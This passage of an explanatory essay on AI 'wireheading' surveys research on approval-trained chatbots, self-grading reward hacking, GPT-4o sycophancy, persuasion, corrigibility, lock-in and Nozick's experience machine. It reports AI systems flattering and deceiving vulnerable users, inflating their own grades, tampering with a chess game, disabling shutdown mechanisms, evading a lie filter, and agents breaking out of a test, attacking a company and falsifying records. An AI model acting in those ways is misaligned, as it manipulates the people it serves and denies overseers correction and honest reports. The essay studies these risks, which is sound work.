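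The study's weakness is that no real people took part. Williams and colleagues decided which simulated users would reward harm, and they concede that the simulated feedback from wavering users was unrealistic. Their study shows only that if a few users reward harmful answers, and the chatbot can recognise those users, it will learn to give them harmful answers. Another 2024 study, which they cite, provides some supporting evidence from real people. In it, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers are right.

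The experiment doesn't test whether an AI manipulates more when it plans further ahead, as the formal models predict. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied training without a user. They trained two small language models to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. After each answer, the model graded its own work from 0 to 1. In one version of the experiment, this grade was the model's reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of the answer's quality.

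Africa and Ting first prove that a model's best strategy is to award itself the top grade at every step, if honest work earns at most 0.2 on average and a top grade always earns 1. Each time, the model gains at least 0.8 over honest work and does not reduce its later rewards, so the result holds however far ahead it plans.

The models learned this strategy. When self-grades counted toward reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to nearly 1, while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. A model trained on the outside measure reached a quality of about 0.20. On average, self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by 0.92.

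Only part of that gap came from the reward. Models whose grades didn't count still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so more than half of the inflation may have been ordinary overconfidence. The film reviews show the reward's effect more clearly, because there the models inflated their grades by about 0.20 when the grades counted and hardly at all when they didn't.

This is self-wireheading, which is only indirectly relevant to the wireheading of people. The model could write its own reward as a number, so it didn't need to persuade or drug anyone. Africa and Ting found that no longer rewarding the model for the grades it gave itself removed much of the problem. That fix is hard to apply to users' approval, because a developer who wants to please users can't easily ignore whether they are pleased.

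More capable models sometimes pursue the score even when they haven't been trained to do so on that task. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess program. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they act, often tampered with the game instead of playing it, much like Omohundro's robot with its win counter. Tampering with a chess game is very different from manipulating a person, but the result is evidence against the hope that a model clever enough to understand what its makers wanted will therefore do it.

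### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a commercial product involved an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and the new version began endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable", behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy.

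OpenAI had wanted to make GPT-4o's personality more intuitive. It trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) it admits that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About five months earlier, Williams and colleagues had warned about training on such ratings.

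This is evidence that training on approval can produce flattery outside a simulation. But it comes from one company's brief explanation of its own mistake, which gives no measure of how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes in the update.

However, users noticed the problem almost at once, and OpenAI restored the older version within a few days. A developer that can undo a bad update that quickly has a strong defence against this kind of failure. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded in its later review that developers should test for personality problems as they would for any safety risk.

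But the defence depends on somebody noticing the problem. GPT-4o flattered people so crudely that they complained and joked about it. If it had flattered only the 2 percent who liked it, as in the simulated therapy conversations, the people who saw the flattery would not have wanted to complain.

OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people get tired of, but not a change that left them permanently satisfied, just as Hibbard's focus on long-term happiness didn't rule out a drug with permanent effects.

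### What users of Claude approved of

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for subtler harm in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without seeing the text themselves, for ones that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this potential for disempowerment.

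Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting what the user believed, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude told some users they were right about elaborate plots against them, and others that they were prophets. In other conversations, it wrote romantic messages that users sent unchanged.

Moderate and severe risks were concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of conversations about software. Software made up roughly 40 percent of all use.

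A single conversation can show a risk of harm, but it often doesn't show what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs in about one conversation in 2,000 that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Most of these users kept believing it. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them were more likely to have regrets, and some said the message "wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated to see how these harms related to approval. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This was also true when users had visibly adopted a false belief, a harm they hadn't noticed. It wasn't true when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

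Ratings alone don't show that Anthropic trains Claude to mislead people, because developers don't usually train chatbots directly on raw ratings. They build a *preference model*, a separate system that predicts which answers people would prefer, and train the chatbot on its predictions. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. For each conversation, they generated up to 32 answers and selected the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the selected answer was disempowering.

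The preference model had been trained to score honest and harmless answers highly, as well as helpful ones, which may have cancelled out the bias seen in the raw ratings. But it didn't reverse that bias, so this preference model would do little to correct a bad habit that an approval-trained chatbot already has.

Among the rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. Newer models may have contributed, or a change in who was leaving ratings, or people growing more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. The study is also limited because Anthropic was evaluating its own product with its own models as judges, and those models sometimes misclassified conversations. On a sample that people had also labelled, the models' labels were within one level of the human ones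 more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

The data also can't show whether the user or the AI started the distortion. In the conversations that distorted beliefs, users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. Someone who wants a chatbot to agree that the neighbours are spying on him will probably find one that does. But an AI that aimed to satisfy people could exploit such a user without inventing anything, because he has already told it what he wants to hear.

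### Coming back without enjoying it

A chatbot might make people want more of it without enjoying it, as an electrode in the brain can. Most studies of companion chatbots can't detect this, because they rely on people's reports of how much they like the chatbot, on the assumption that wanting follows liking. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured wanting and liking separately.

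Researchers took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting activity along that direction, they made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, confided in the user and claimed to have had their own experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation.

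To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked participants after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the warm versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones gradually more so.

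As a measure of wanting, participants reported each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and grew slightly faster over the month. People who had talked to a warm version were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but they felt less understood as the weeks went by.

The warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but after a month they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

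This looks like a mild version of the split between wanting and liking that Berridge found in rats. It rests on weaker measures. Sadness at the end of a conversation isn't the same thing as a drive to start another one, and much of the increase came in the last week, when people knew that they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues also ran a test of behaviour, in which participants could give up some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot. Although 44 percent did so, the warm versions as a group got no more goodbyes than the cold ones. (The moderately warm version got the most.)

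Kirk and colleagues sorted participants into four groups according to whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. The group that worried the researchers was the 23 percent of participants who had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The chatbot's warmth explains only a small part of that figure. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person ended up in that group. Among people who had a warm chatbot and also talked to it about their feelings, there was about one extra person for every 11.

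The researchers set the warmth by hand, so the trial doesn't show that training on approval would produce it. Such training might, however, because developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when warm chatbots had their biggest advantage in the trial. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek relationships had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Companies may simply have decided that customers like a friendly product, so this trend is weak evidence about the effect of ratings.

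Participants liked the cooler versions more as time went on, so a company that judged its chatbots after a month would have less reason to make them clingy. The warmest version also put people off. A moderately warm AI would be better at keeping people coming back, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that participants found most attractive.

### How persuasive chatbots are

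A system's tendency to influence people for approval is separate from its ability to do so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models were instructed to persuade, so the results don't show what they would do without that instruction.

Participants gave their opinion on a British policy question, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and gave their opinion again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. None of the 275 people who argued against it in the first two studies was reliably more persuasive.

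In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a chat about something else, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage came from writing longer replies faster. It wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached with its help. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

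These models won by saying more, rather than through the uncanny insight into each person's mind that an AI tends to have in stories where it talks people into wireheading. Saying more is less sinister, but it may also be easier to scale up, because an AI can talk to millions of people at once without getting tired.

The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared. When participants in the charity experiment faced a new decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on it. One conversation doesn't remake a person's values, and opinions on a policy question are probably easier to change than opinions on whether one's own life is going well. An AI companion that talks to someone every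 day could keep renewing its influence, but these experiments didn't test that.

Warnings can also help people resist manipulation. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some of them saw on-screen warnings that pointed out manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained what its aim might be. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people who saw no warnings.

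That is a large effect for on-screen labels, but they need a detector that recognises the tactics, and the chatbot in this experiment hadn't learned to evade it. The simulated booking assistant did learn to evade a filter that caught only its lies. If a developer used the warnings as a training signal, the chatbot might learn to manipulate people without triggering them, so it would be wiser to keep the warnings out of training and use them only to protect people.

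### From flattery to tampering

Flattery and companionship aren't wireheading in the strict sense. Learning to provide them makes an AI system more likely to wirehead people with electrodes only if what it learns generalizes to other ways of getting high ratings.

Chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on one kind of harmful conversation also behaved badly in other versions of the same situation, and often in quite different situations. But all of these situations were still conversations with a user who would rate them, so the models didn't have to discover a new kind of action.

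In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, beginning with political flattery, and then gave them a chance to tamper with their own reward. Williams and colleagues point out that the models did this only in very rare cases, even though the researchers had carefully designed the series to lead up to it. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether flattery leads to something worse, and the result is on the whole reassuring. But the models were much weaker than today's, and they tampered with code rather than people.

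The closest thing to evidence of a plan comes from the simulated therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning privately before it answered. When it was about to encourage a vulnerable user to do something harmful, it nearly always wrote that this would be good for the user, and its reasoning often justified deceiving the user for their own benefit. The reasoning rarely led it to better advice. Such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and Williams and colleagues do not treat them as proof of intent.

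Still, a system that had learned to say that whatever people reward is good for them could say the same of a wireheading electrode, and a suffering patient might well agree. None of these studies found a system planning to act on anyone's reward circuits, but none gave a system the means to do so.

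## Why the outcome would be hard to reverse

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users complained, the company was able to change the system, and it had an older version to restore. Rescuing a wireheaded population would likewise require that somebody wants the change, that the AI allows it or is too weak to stop it, and that there is something to go back to. If any one of these conditions is permanently missing, the wireheading is permanent.

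### An AI that protects its goal

Muehlhauser and Helm stipulate that there is "no turning back" once their Golem Genie has its moral theory. A real AI would need a reason to resist if its makers changed their minds. Hudson (2025) explains in *Corrigibility Transformation* that almost any goal gives it one, because the AI is less likely to achieve a goal if it stops pursuing it. This applies whether the AI is shut down or given a new goal. An AI that aims to keep eight billion people in bliss would treat an order to release them as a threat to their happiness, even if it didn't fear death or dislike anybody. If it was powerful enough to alter most of humanity, it could probably resist the order too.

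Tests of current models provide some evidence that AI systems resist shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports on more than 100,000 trials with 13 models by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Several models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 percent of trials in which they had explicit instructions not to interfere. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this evidence is weak, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it, and nobody stood to suffer serious harm. It adds that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

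*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise warns that a model can choose to keep running in a test without any motive to preserve itself. But it cites a 2023 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that more training on human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Training on human feedback is also the kind most likely to produce an AI that seeks people's approval.

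In February 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* called the evidence for deliberate AI scheming limited and often anecdotal. A larger case followed in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that agents had also falsified records of their actions. The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test rather than to protect their goals, but an AI that hides its actions is harder to correct, whatever its goals are.

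Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it has no incentive to resist correction. One way to make an AI corrigible is to keep it unsure of what people want, so that it treats a shutdown request as information about their wishes. Hudson notes that this works only if the AI already aims at what people want, which nobody knows how to ensure. Hudson proposes a method meant to work for an AI with nearly any goal.

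In Hudson's example, an AI on a grid has to cross a tile to reach a target, and the tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere prevents these requests. If the designers don't intervene, the AI goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If they forbid refusal, it presses the button first. If they reward it for accepting requests, it may trigger them on purpose.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reaching the target is worth 10 points, the detour to the button loses 1 point, and the tile requests a shutdown half the time. Going straight to the target and refusing shutdown is worth 10 points, pressing the button first is worth 9, and going straight to the target and accepting shutdown is worth 5. Hudson first lets the AI refuse without penalty, so pressing the button only loses it a point. The new goal then gives the AI the points each action would have been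 worth if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The AI now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown, because that is worth slightly more than 10 points. It receives those points when it chooses the action, so a later shutdown doesn't reduce them.

In Hudson's experiments the method worked on simple grids, and instructions based on it made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. But the method is designed to leave the AI's other behavior unchanged, so an AI with a bad idea of happiness would still wirehead people and then wait for an order to stop. That order has to come through channels the designers set up, and the people who would send it might be wireheaded themselves. Hudson warns that the method doesn't strictly discourage actions that block corrections without lowering the AI's score, and wireheading those people would raise it.

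A corrigible AI is safe only while someone it hasn't altered is watching it. That oversight may be enough if the AI starts with a single patient, because her family would notice, but it wouldn't help if the AI altered everyone at once.

### Asking someone who no longer wants out

Suppose a woman tells her friends on Monday that she would never accept wireheading. An AI wireheads her on Tuesday, and on Wednesday she says that nothing better has ever happened to her. On Thursday somebody disconnects her and asks again whether she would accept it.

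On Monday she knows what she cares about but has not yet felt the wire's effect. By Wednesday she has, and her report is reasonable evidence of what it feels like. But her approval is no evidence that the AI did right by her, because the wire produces it and would do so even if the AI had burned down her workshop.

A person's approval of a treatment can be informative even when the treatment affects her judgment. An antidepressant that works changes the mood of the patient assessing it, yet doctors still listen when she says she is better. Patients on antidepressants complain about side effects, and many stop taking them, so their approval tells a doctor something because they might have withheld it. A wireheaded person can't withhold approval, so hers isn't evidence that the treatment is good for her.

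Craving can distort her opinion on Thursday, even though that opinion seems the best informed because only then has she lived both ways. It may have distorted the judgment of Portenoy's patient when she demanded her stimulator back. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, suggest that a single very intense pleasure could leave a memory that people keep pursuing, and they compare this to the intrusive memories of trauma. They also expect heavy stimulation to dull people's enjoyment of everything else. Her opinion a year later, when the craving has faded, is more reliable, but it still isn't neutral, because whoever restored her decided how much of the memory to leave.

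Her opinion on Monday should settle whether the AI may start, because it is the only opinion available when the AI has to decide, and the AI did not influence it. It shouldn't bind her forever, though, because people refuse things they would have come to love, and judging only by their original wishes can hold them to ambitions they have outgrown. Once she has recovered and is free to return to the wire, her later opinion should settle whether she does.

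Suppose an AI wireheads a woman who had refused it, and she then wants to stay connected. A rescuer who disconnects her overrides what she wants at that moment, just as the AI did. The cases differ because she had refused the AI, and because a year off the wire would leave her able to choose either life, while staying on it wouldn't. If she had freely asked beforehand to be connected and never disconnected, the rescuer would have a much weaker case, and perhaps none.

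On the wire, she won't ask for a year off, so somebody else has to arrange it.

### When nobody is left to intervene

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that a society can be locked in even if the people in power are able to change it, because they might never do so. MacAskill borrows a definition from *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, there is real uncertainty about how a feature of society will turn out in the long run before it locks in, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A population could therefore be locked into wireheading even if everyone could easily switch it off.

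MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove the things that have kept history moving. To critics who say that history never stands still for long, he replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. Rulers could give an AI a constitution to enforce and store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident would destroy it. They could periodically reload the original to check whether the working copies have drifted. They could also design the next generation of people to approve of the regime, and would then hardly need police. New inventions would stop disrupting the regime once there was little left to invent, and a government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

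MacAskill's argument is mostly about human rulers and their values, but it also applies quite well to an AI that wireheads people. The AI doesn't age or need an heir, and its subjects approve of the regime from the day it alters them. If there are children, they could be wireheaded at birth and would have no earlier life to remember.

The AI's control wouldn't have to be complete at the start. MacAskill imagines rulers who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the chance of failure shrinks as the periods get longer. If the chance is 10 percent in every period, the regime has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and its chances keep falling towards zero. If the chance starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 percent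 chance of lasting forever.

Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic, and there is no track record because all software is less than a century old. Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays about the effects of advanced AI rely on lock-in, but in *weak point in most important century lock in* he calls lock-in one of their weakest points and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

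People would also lose the skills needed to reverse the outcome. The surgeons who could remove an implant and the engineers who could shut down a data centre would die or fall out of practice within a working lifetime. Their manuals might survive, but they would help only if someone wanted to read them, and they wouldn't cover equipment the AI had designed for itself.

### Choosing the wire one at a time

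A society could also reach that point without force, as people chose wireheading one by one, each for reasons that seemed good at the time. Turchin and Denkenberger list what a pleasure technology would need in order to endanger a civilisation this way. It would spread mainly as knowledge, for example as a new setting for an implant that people already have, so the police would have no supply to seize. It would be easy to use, make people want higher doses and give them a reason to recruit their friends. A philosophy that praised it would help it spread. Its harm would have to show up late, because if it killed people within a week, others would avoid it.

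Heroin doesn't fit the list very well, since nearly everyone knows its consequences. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that most people never try hard drugs, even though they could get them, and that societies have usually found ways to live with new addictions. They think wireheading is very unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but expect it to contribute to a decline through lower birth rates, overdoses and neglect. For now, the need for surgery also deters most people. Turchin and Denkenberger put the price of deep brain stimulation at $30,000 to $50,000 and the risk of bleeding in the brain at about 3 percent.

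A capable AI could make the surgery cheap and safe. More importantly, it could do everyone's work. A society of wireheads normally can't last, because some people have to remain unwired to grow food and repair machines, and those people can also end the practice. If machines did all the work, nobody would need to remain unwired, so there might be nobody left to end it. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine people asking an AI to make one situation after another more pleasant, with no natural stopping point.

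In theory, each of these people could quit. But MacAskill describes preferences that include a wish to keep them, such as wanting to obey a religious teacher and wanting to go on wanting that. People who can edit their own desires could likewise choose bliss together with a desire never to give it up. Unlike the carpenter, they would have consented beforehand, which carries some moral weight. It carries less for the last to join, because someone whose friends and family are all wireheaded has to choose between wireheading and being alone.

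### An AI that does as people ask

People might also lose the ability to turn back even if nobody chose wireheading and the AI never did anything they objected to. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) rejects the common view that an AI is safe if it does what people intend. The paper is concerned with agency, people's power to control their present and future goals. The common view treats intentions as fixed at the start, but an AI's advice affects what people intend next, which then affects its next piece of advice. An AI that helps someone choose might drop a few options from consideration each time, until only one is left.

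Mitelut and colleagues argue that reducing people's agency eventually becomes the simplest way to satisfy them, even for an AI that seeks no power. This is plausible, because a person with few and predictable wishes is easy to serve. In their simulations, an AI drastically changed human values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on those values.

A weak influence that always pushes in the same direction could eventually outweigh stronger influences that push at random. Suppose other influences push a person's values by one unit a day in random directions, while the AI pushes them by a tenth of a unit a day, always in the same direction. Random pushes largely cancel out, so after *n* days they will typically have moved the person's values about √*n* units, while the AI will have moved them *n*/10 units. Both come to ten units after 100 days,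 and the AI's influence is larger from then on. If the AI pushes by only a hundredth of a unit a day, the two are equal after 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

Real influences aren't random, since parents and churches also push in one direction for years. The effects of a single conversation with a persuasive chatbot mostly faded within months, so an AI would need to keep pushing.

This kind of drift is hard to reverse because there is no single moment when people are asked to accept it and could refuse. People also might not feel that they were losing control because, as Mitelut and colleagues point out, the feeling of control can be manipulated and doesn't guarantee actual control.

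They propose giving the AI a separate goal of preserving agency, with hard limits on how far it may influence values. They acknowledge that nobody could compute the effects on everyone's agency. Preserving agency would slow a drift towards wireheading, but agency includes the freedom to choose wireheading, so an AI that respected it perfectly might have to let people do so.

### How it could still end

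The case for permanence assumes that the AI alters everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that everyone would succumb, and they expect natural selection to favour people who refuse. If 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, refused and doubled in number every 30 years while the wireheads had no children, the refusers would number eight billion in about 200 years. Such a recovery would require the AI to leave refusers alone, as it might if wireheading began as a consumer product. An AI scored on everyone's happiness would have reason to target refusers first, because they would be the least happy people.

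The wire might also affect people unevenly. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a 1976 experiment in which monkeys could give themselves stimulant drugs almost without limit. Most of those with cocaine or amphetamines died within five days, but three of the five with diethylpropion, an appetite suppressant, survived the whole month. One monkey was eating normally again by day 13 while still taking the drug. If the wire did not work on just 2 percent of people, 160 million would have a motive to end the wireheading, although the AI could keep adjusting their treatment until it worked.

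Wireheading also lasts only as long as the equipment works. Electrodes degrade and may damage the neurons around them. An AI that needs people to stay wireheaded would replace the electrodes, so faulty parts matter mainly if the AI fails too. Turchin and Denkenberger consider an AI that runs the world, wireheads itself and halts, which would probably stop the medical implants it controls. People would then wake up in withdrawal, dependent on farms and power stations that none of them knew how to run, and many might not survive.

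If more than one AI held power, a rival AI could help the wireheaded people only if it could reach them and had a reason to free them. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, would have no such reason. MacAskill adds that if defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, each power could keep what it started with indefinitely. In that case, a wireheaded continent could exist beside a free one for a very long time.

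Recovery from addiction suggests that altered people can still want to stop. In the 1970s the sociologist Lee Robins tracked American soldiers after they returned from Vietnam and found that only about one in eight of those who had been addicted to heroin there became addicted again within three years. These soldiers had left a place where heroin was cheap and easy to find, whereas wireheads would still have the stimulator in their brains. Portenoy's patient asked for help while she still had her stimulator, so wireheads can also want to stop. But an AI scored on contentment would treat that wish as a fault and correct it.

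A sufficiently skilled second AI could operate on people as well as the first one did, but its main difficulty would be finding out what they used to be like. If the first AI had only stimulated their brains with a current, their old desires might still be there, and switching off the current could be enough. If it had rewritten those desires, the second AI would need a record of them, such as a detailed brain scan from before the change. Letters and films would give it only a rough idea of what people had been like. People wireheaded since birth would have no earlier self to restore, so the second AI would have to decide what they should want, repeating the wrong done by the first.

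## What people say when offered a life of artificial pleasure

An AI that rewrites people's desires destroys the best evidence of what they wanted before. Researchers can still ask people whom no AI has altered. Philosophers have for years asked such people whether they would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, though their aim was to learn whether the answer refutes hedonism.

### Nozick's offer

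In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a tank in which scientists stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while she is in the tank she thinks they are really happening. Anyone else can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay outside to look after them.

Nozick expected people to refuse. They want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. And the machine confines them to a world that people made. He then imagined further machines to meet these objections, including one that turns users into whoever they would like to be and one that produces whatever results they would have produced in the world.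 He still found the machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them.

The argument is that if only how a life feels matters, a person who turns down the machine gives up a better life for nothing. Most people do turn it down, so something else must matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this doesn't follow directly, because most people also value wealth, and a person who doesn't value it isn't making a mistake. A more careful version is that contact with reality is good in itself, and that this best explains why so many people care about reality and refuse the machine. The surveys matter to this version because researchers have used them to look for other explanations of the refusals.

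Nozick's experience machine supplies a whole life that the user chooses, including friends and setbacks, while an electrode in the reward circuits supplies one feeling. The machine also has to deceive its user, whereas a wireheaded person might see the world accurately and feel wonderful whatever happened. Finally, Nozick asks people whether they would plug in, but an AI scored on human happiness might wirehead them without asking.

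Someone who would accept the experience machine might therefore refuse the electrode. Someone who objects only to the deception might refuse the machine but accept the electrode. In a 1989 version of the argument, Nozick adds an objection that applies to both. People want their happiness to be a fitting response to their lives, and a wireheaded person's happiness isn't a response to anything in his life.

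### How many people refuse

In a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 1,642 philosophers answered the question "would you enter?" about the experience machine. *Survey Results* gives 77 percent against entering and 13 percent in favour. In *Editors' thoughts*, the organisers wonder whether they should have asked if entering is rational. The answers could differ, since a mother might think the machine would be best for her but still say she wouldn't enter because of her children.

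Students answer in much the same way. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students (84 percent) preferred reality after reading Nozick's original text. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, which used a shorter text, 71 percent preferred reality.

The lowest figure for refusal comes from an updated version of the scenario in a set of workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018). Weijers told 140 Americans recruited online that they had already tried the machine, and that life in it was vastly more enjoyable and free of illness and disability. When he asked what would be best for them, ignoring the effects on anyone else, 58 percent said they should stay out. He had changed the wording and also surveyed paid adults instead of students, so either change could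 explain the drop from 84 percent.

### People who learn they are already inside

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should also want to leave it when they learn that they have been inside all along. Adam Kolber suggested this reversal in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard tested it on American undergraduates in a study published in 2010. In his story, which McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes from, an official apologizes and explains that the operators connected the wrong person by mistake. The student can return to real life, or stay in the machine and forget the conversation.

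De Brigard gave different students different accounts of the real life waiting for them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results:

| What the student learns about real life | Share who would leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 percent |
| The student is in a maximum security prison | 13 percent |
| The student is a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 percent |

The Monaco result is the most informative because students had a reason to leave for a millionaire's life whether they cared about pleasure or reality, yet half chose to stay. De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. On this view, people refuse Nozick's machine because it would take them away from the life they know, and they would be just as reluctant to leave that life if it were an illusion.

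Status quo bias is well established outside philosophy. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four decision problems from the 1988 study that first demonstrated the bias, and found strong support for it in three of them. Each of its two experiments had just over 300 American participants. So it would be surprising if the bias had no effect on a decision as large as whether to accept a life of artificial pleasure.

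But De Brigard's evidence is thin. Each group had only 24 students, so 54 percent is 13 people. He also didn't ask any of them Nozick's original question, so nobody knows how many would have refused to plug in. About half the students chose reality when it was neither terrible nor wonderful, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only the 13 percent who would leave for a prison cell, which makes the reversal look much stronger than it was.

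The students would also lose everyone they know if they left. The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that this loss makes De Brigard's choice unlike Nozick's, and his own surveys suggested that it exaggerates the bias. A woman who stays in the machine for a husband she has known for twenty years isn't irrational in the same way as an investor who never looks at his portfolio. De Brigard maintains his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding risk aversion as another explanation and pointing out that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

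The reversed version is also evidence about whether people would want to be rescued. De Brigard's students had ordinary desires and no craving for the machine, yet in two of the three groups about half said they would stay if they learned that their life was simulated. An AI that put people into pleasant simulations might be able to keep many of them there without changing their desires.

### Malfunctions, duties and Boris

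Survey respondents don't always accept the story's terms. Weijers asked his students to explain their answers, and about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Some said they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick stipulates that nobody depends on them. Another 9 percent thought it would be depressing to come out every two years. Some people may also refuse because they fear the moment of plugging in, much as people put off going to the dentist.

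Weijers counted a further 10 percent as having overactive imaginations because they called the machine things like scary or unnatural. That seems unfair, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing, so a student who objects to it may have understood the question.

Training in philosophy doesn't much help people take the story as written. Löhr compared philosophers with other people in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018). Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the others misread or overrode the story. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son."

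Weijers tried to remove these distractions one at a time. In his final version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must choose either the machine or reality for good, and he will forget having chosen. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring his family and assuming that the machine works perfectly.

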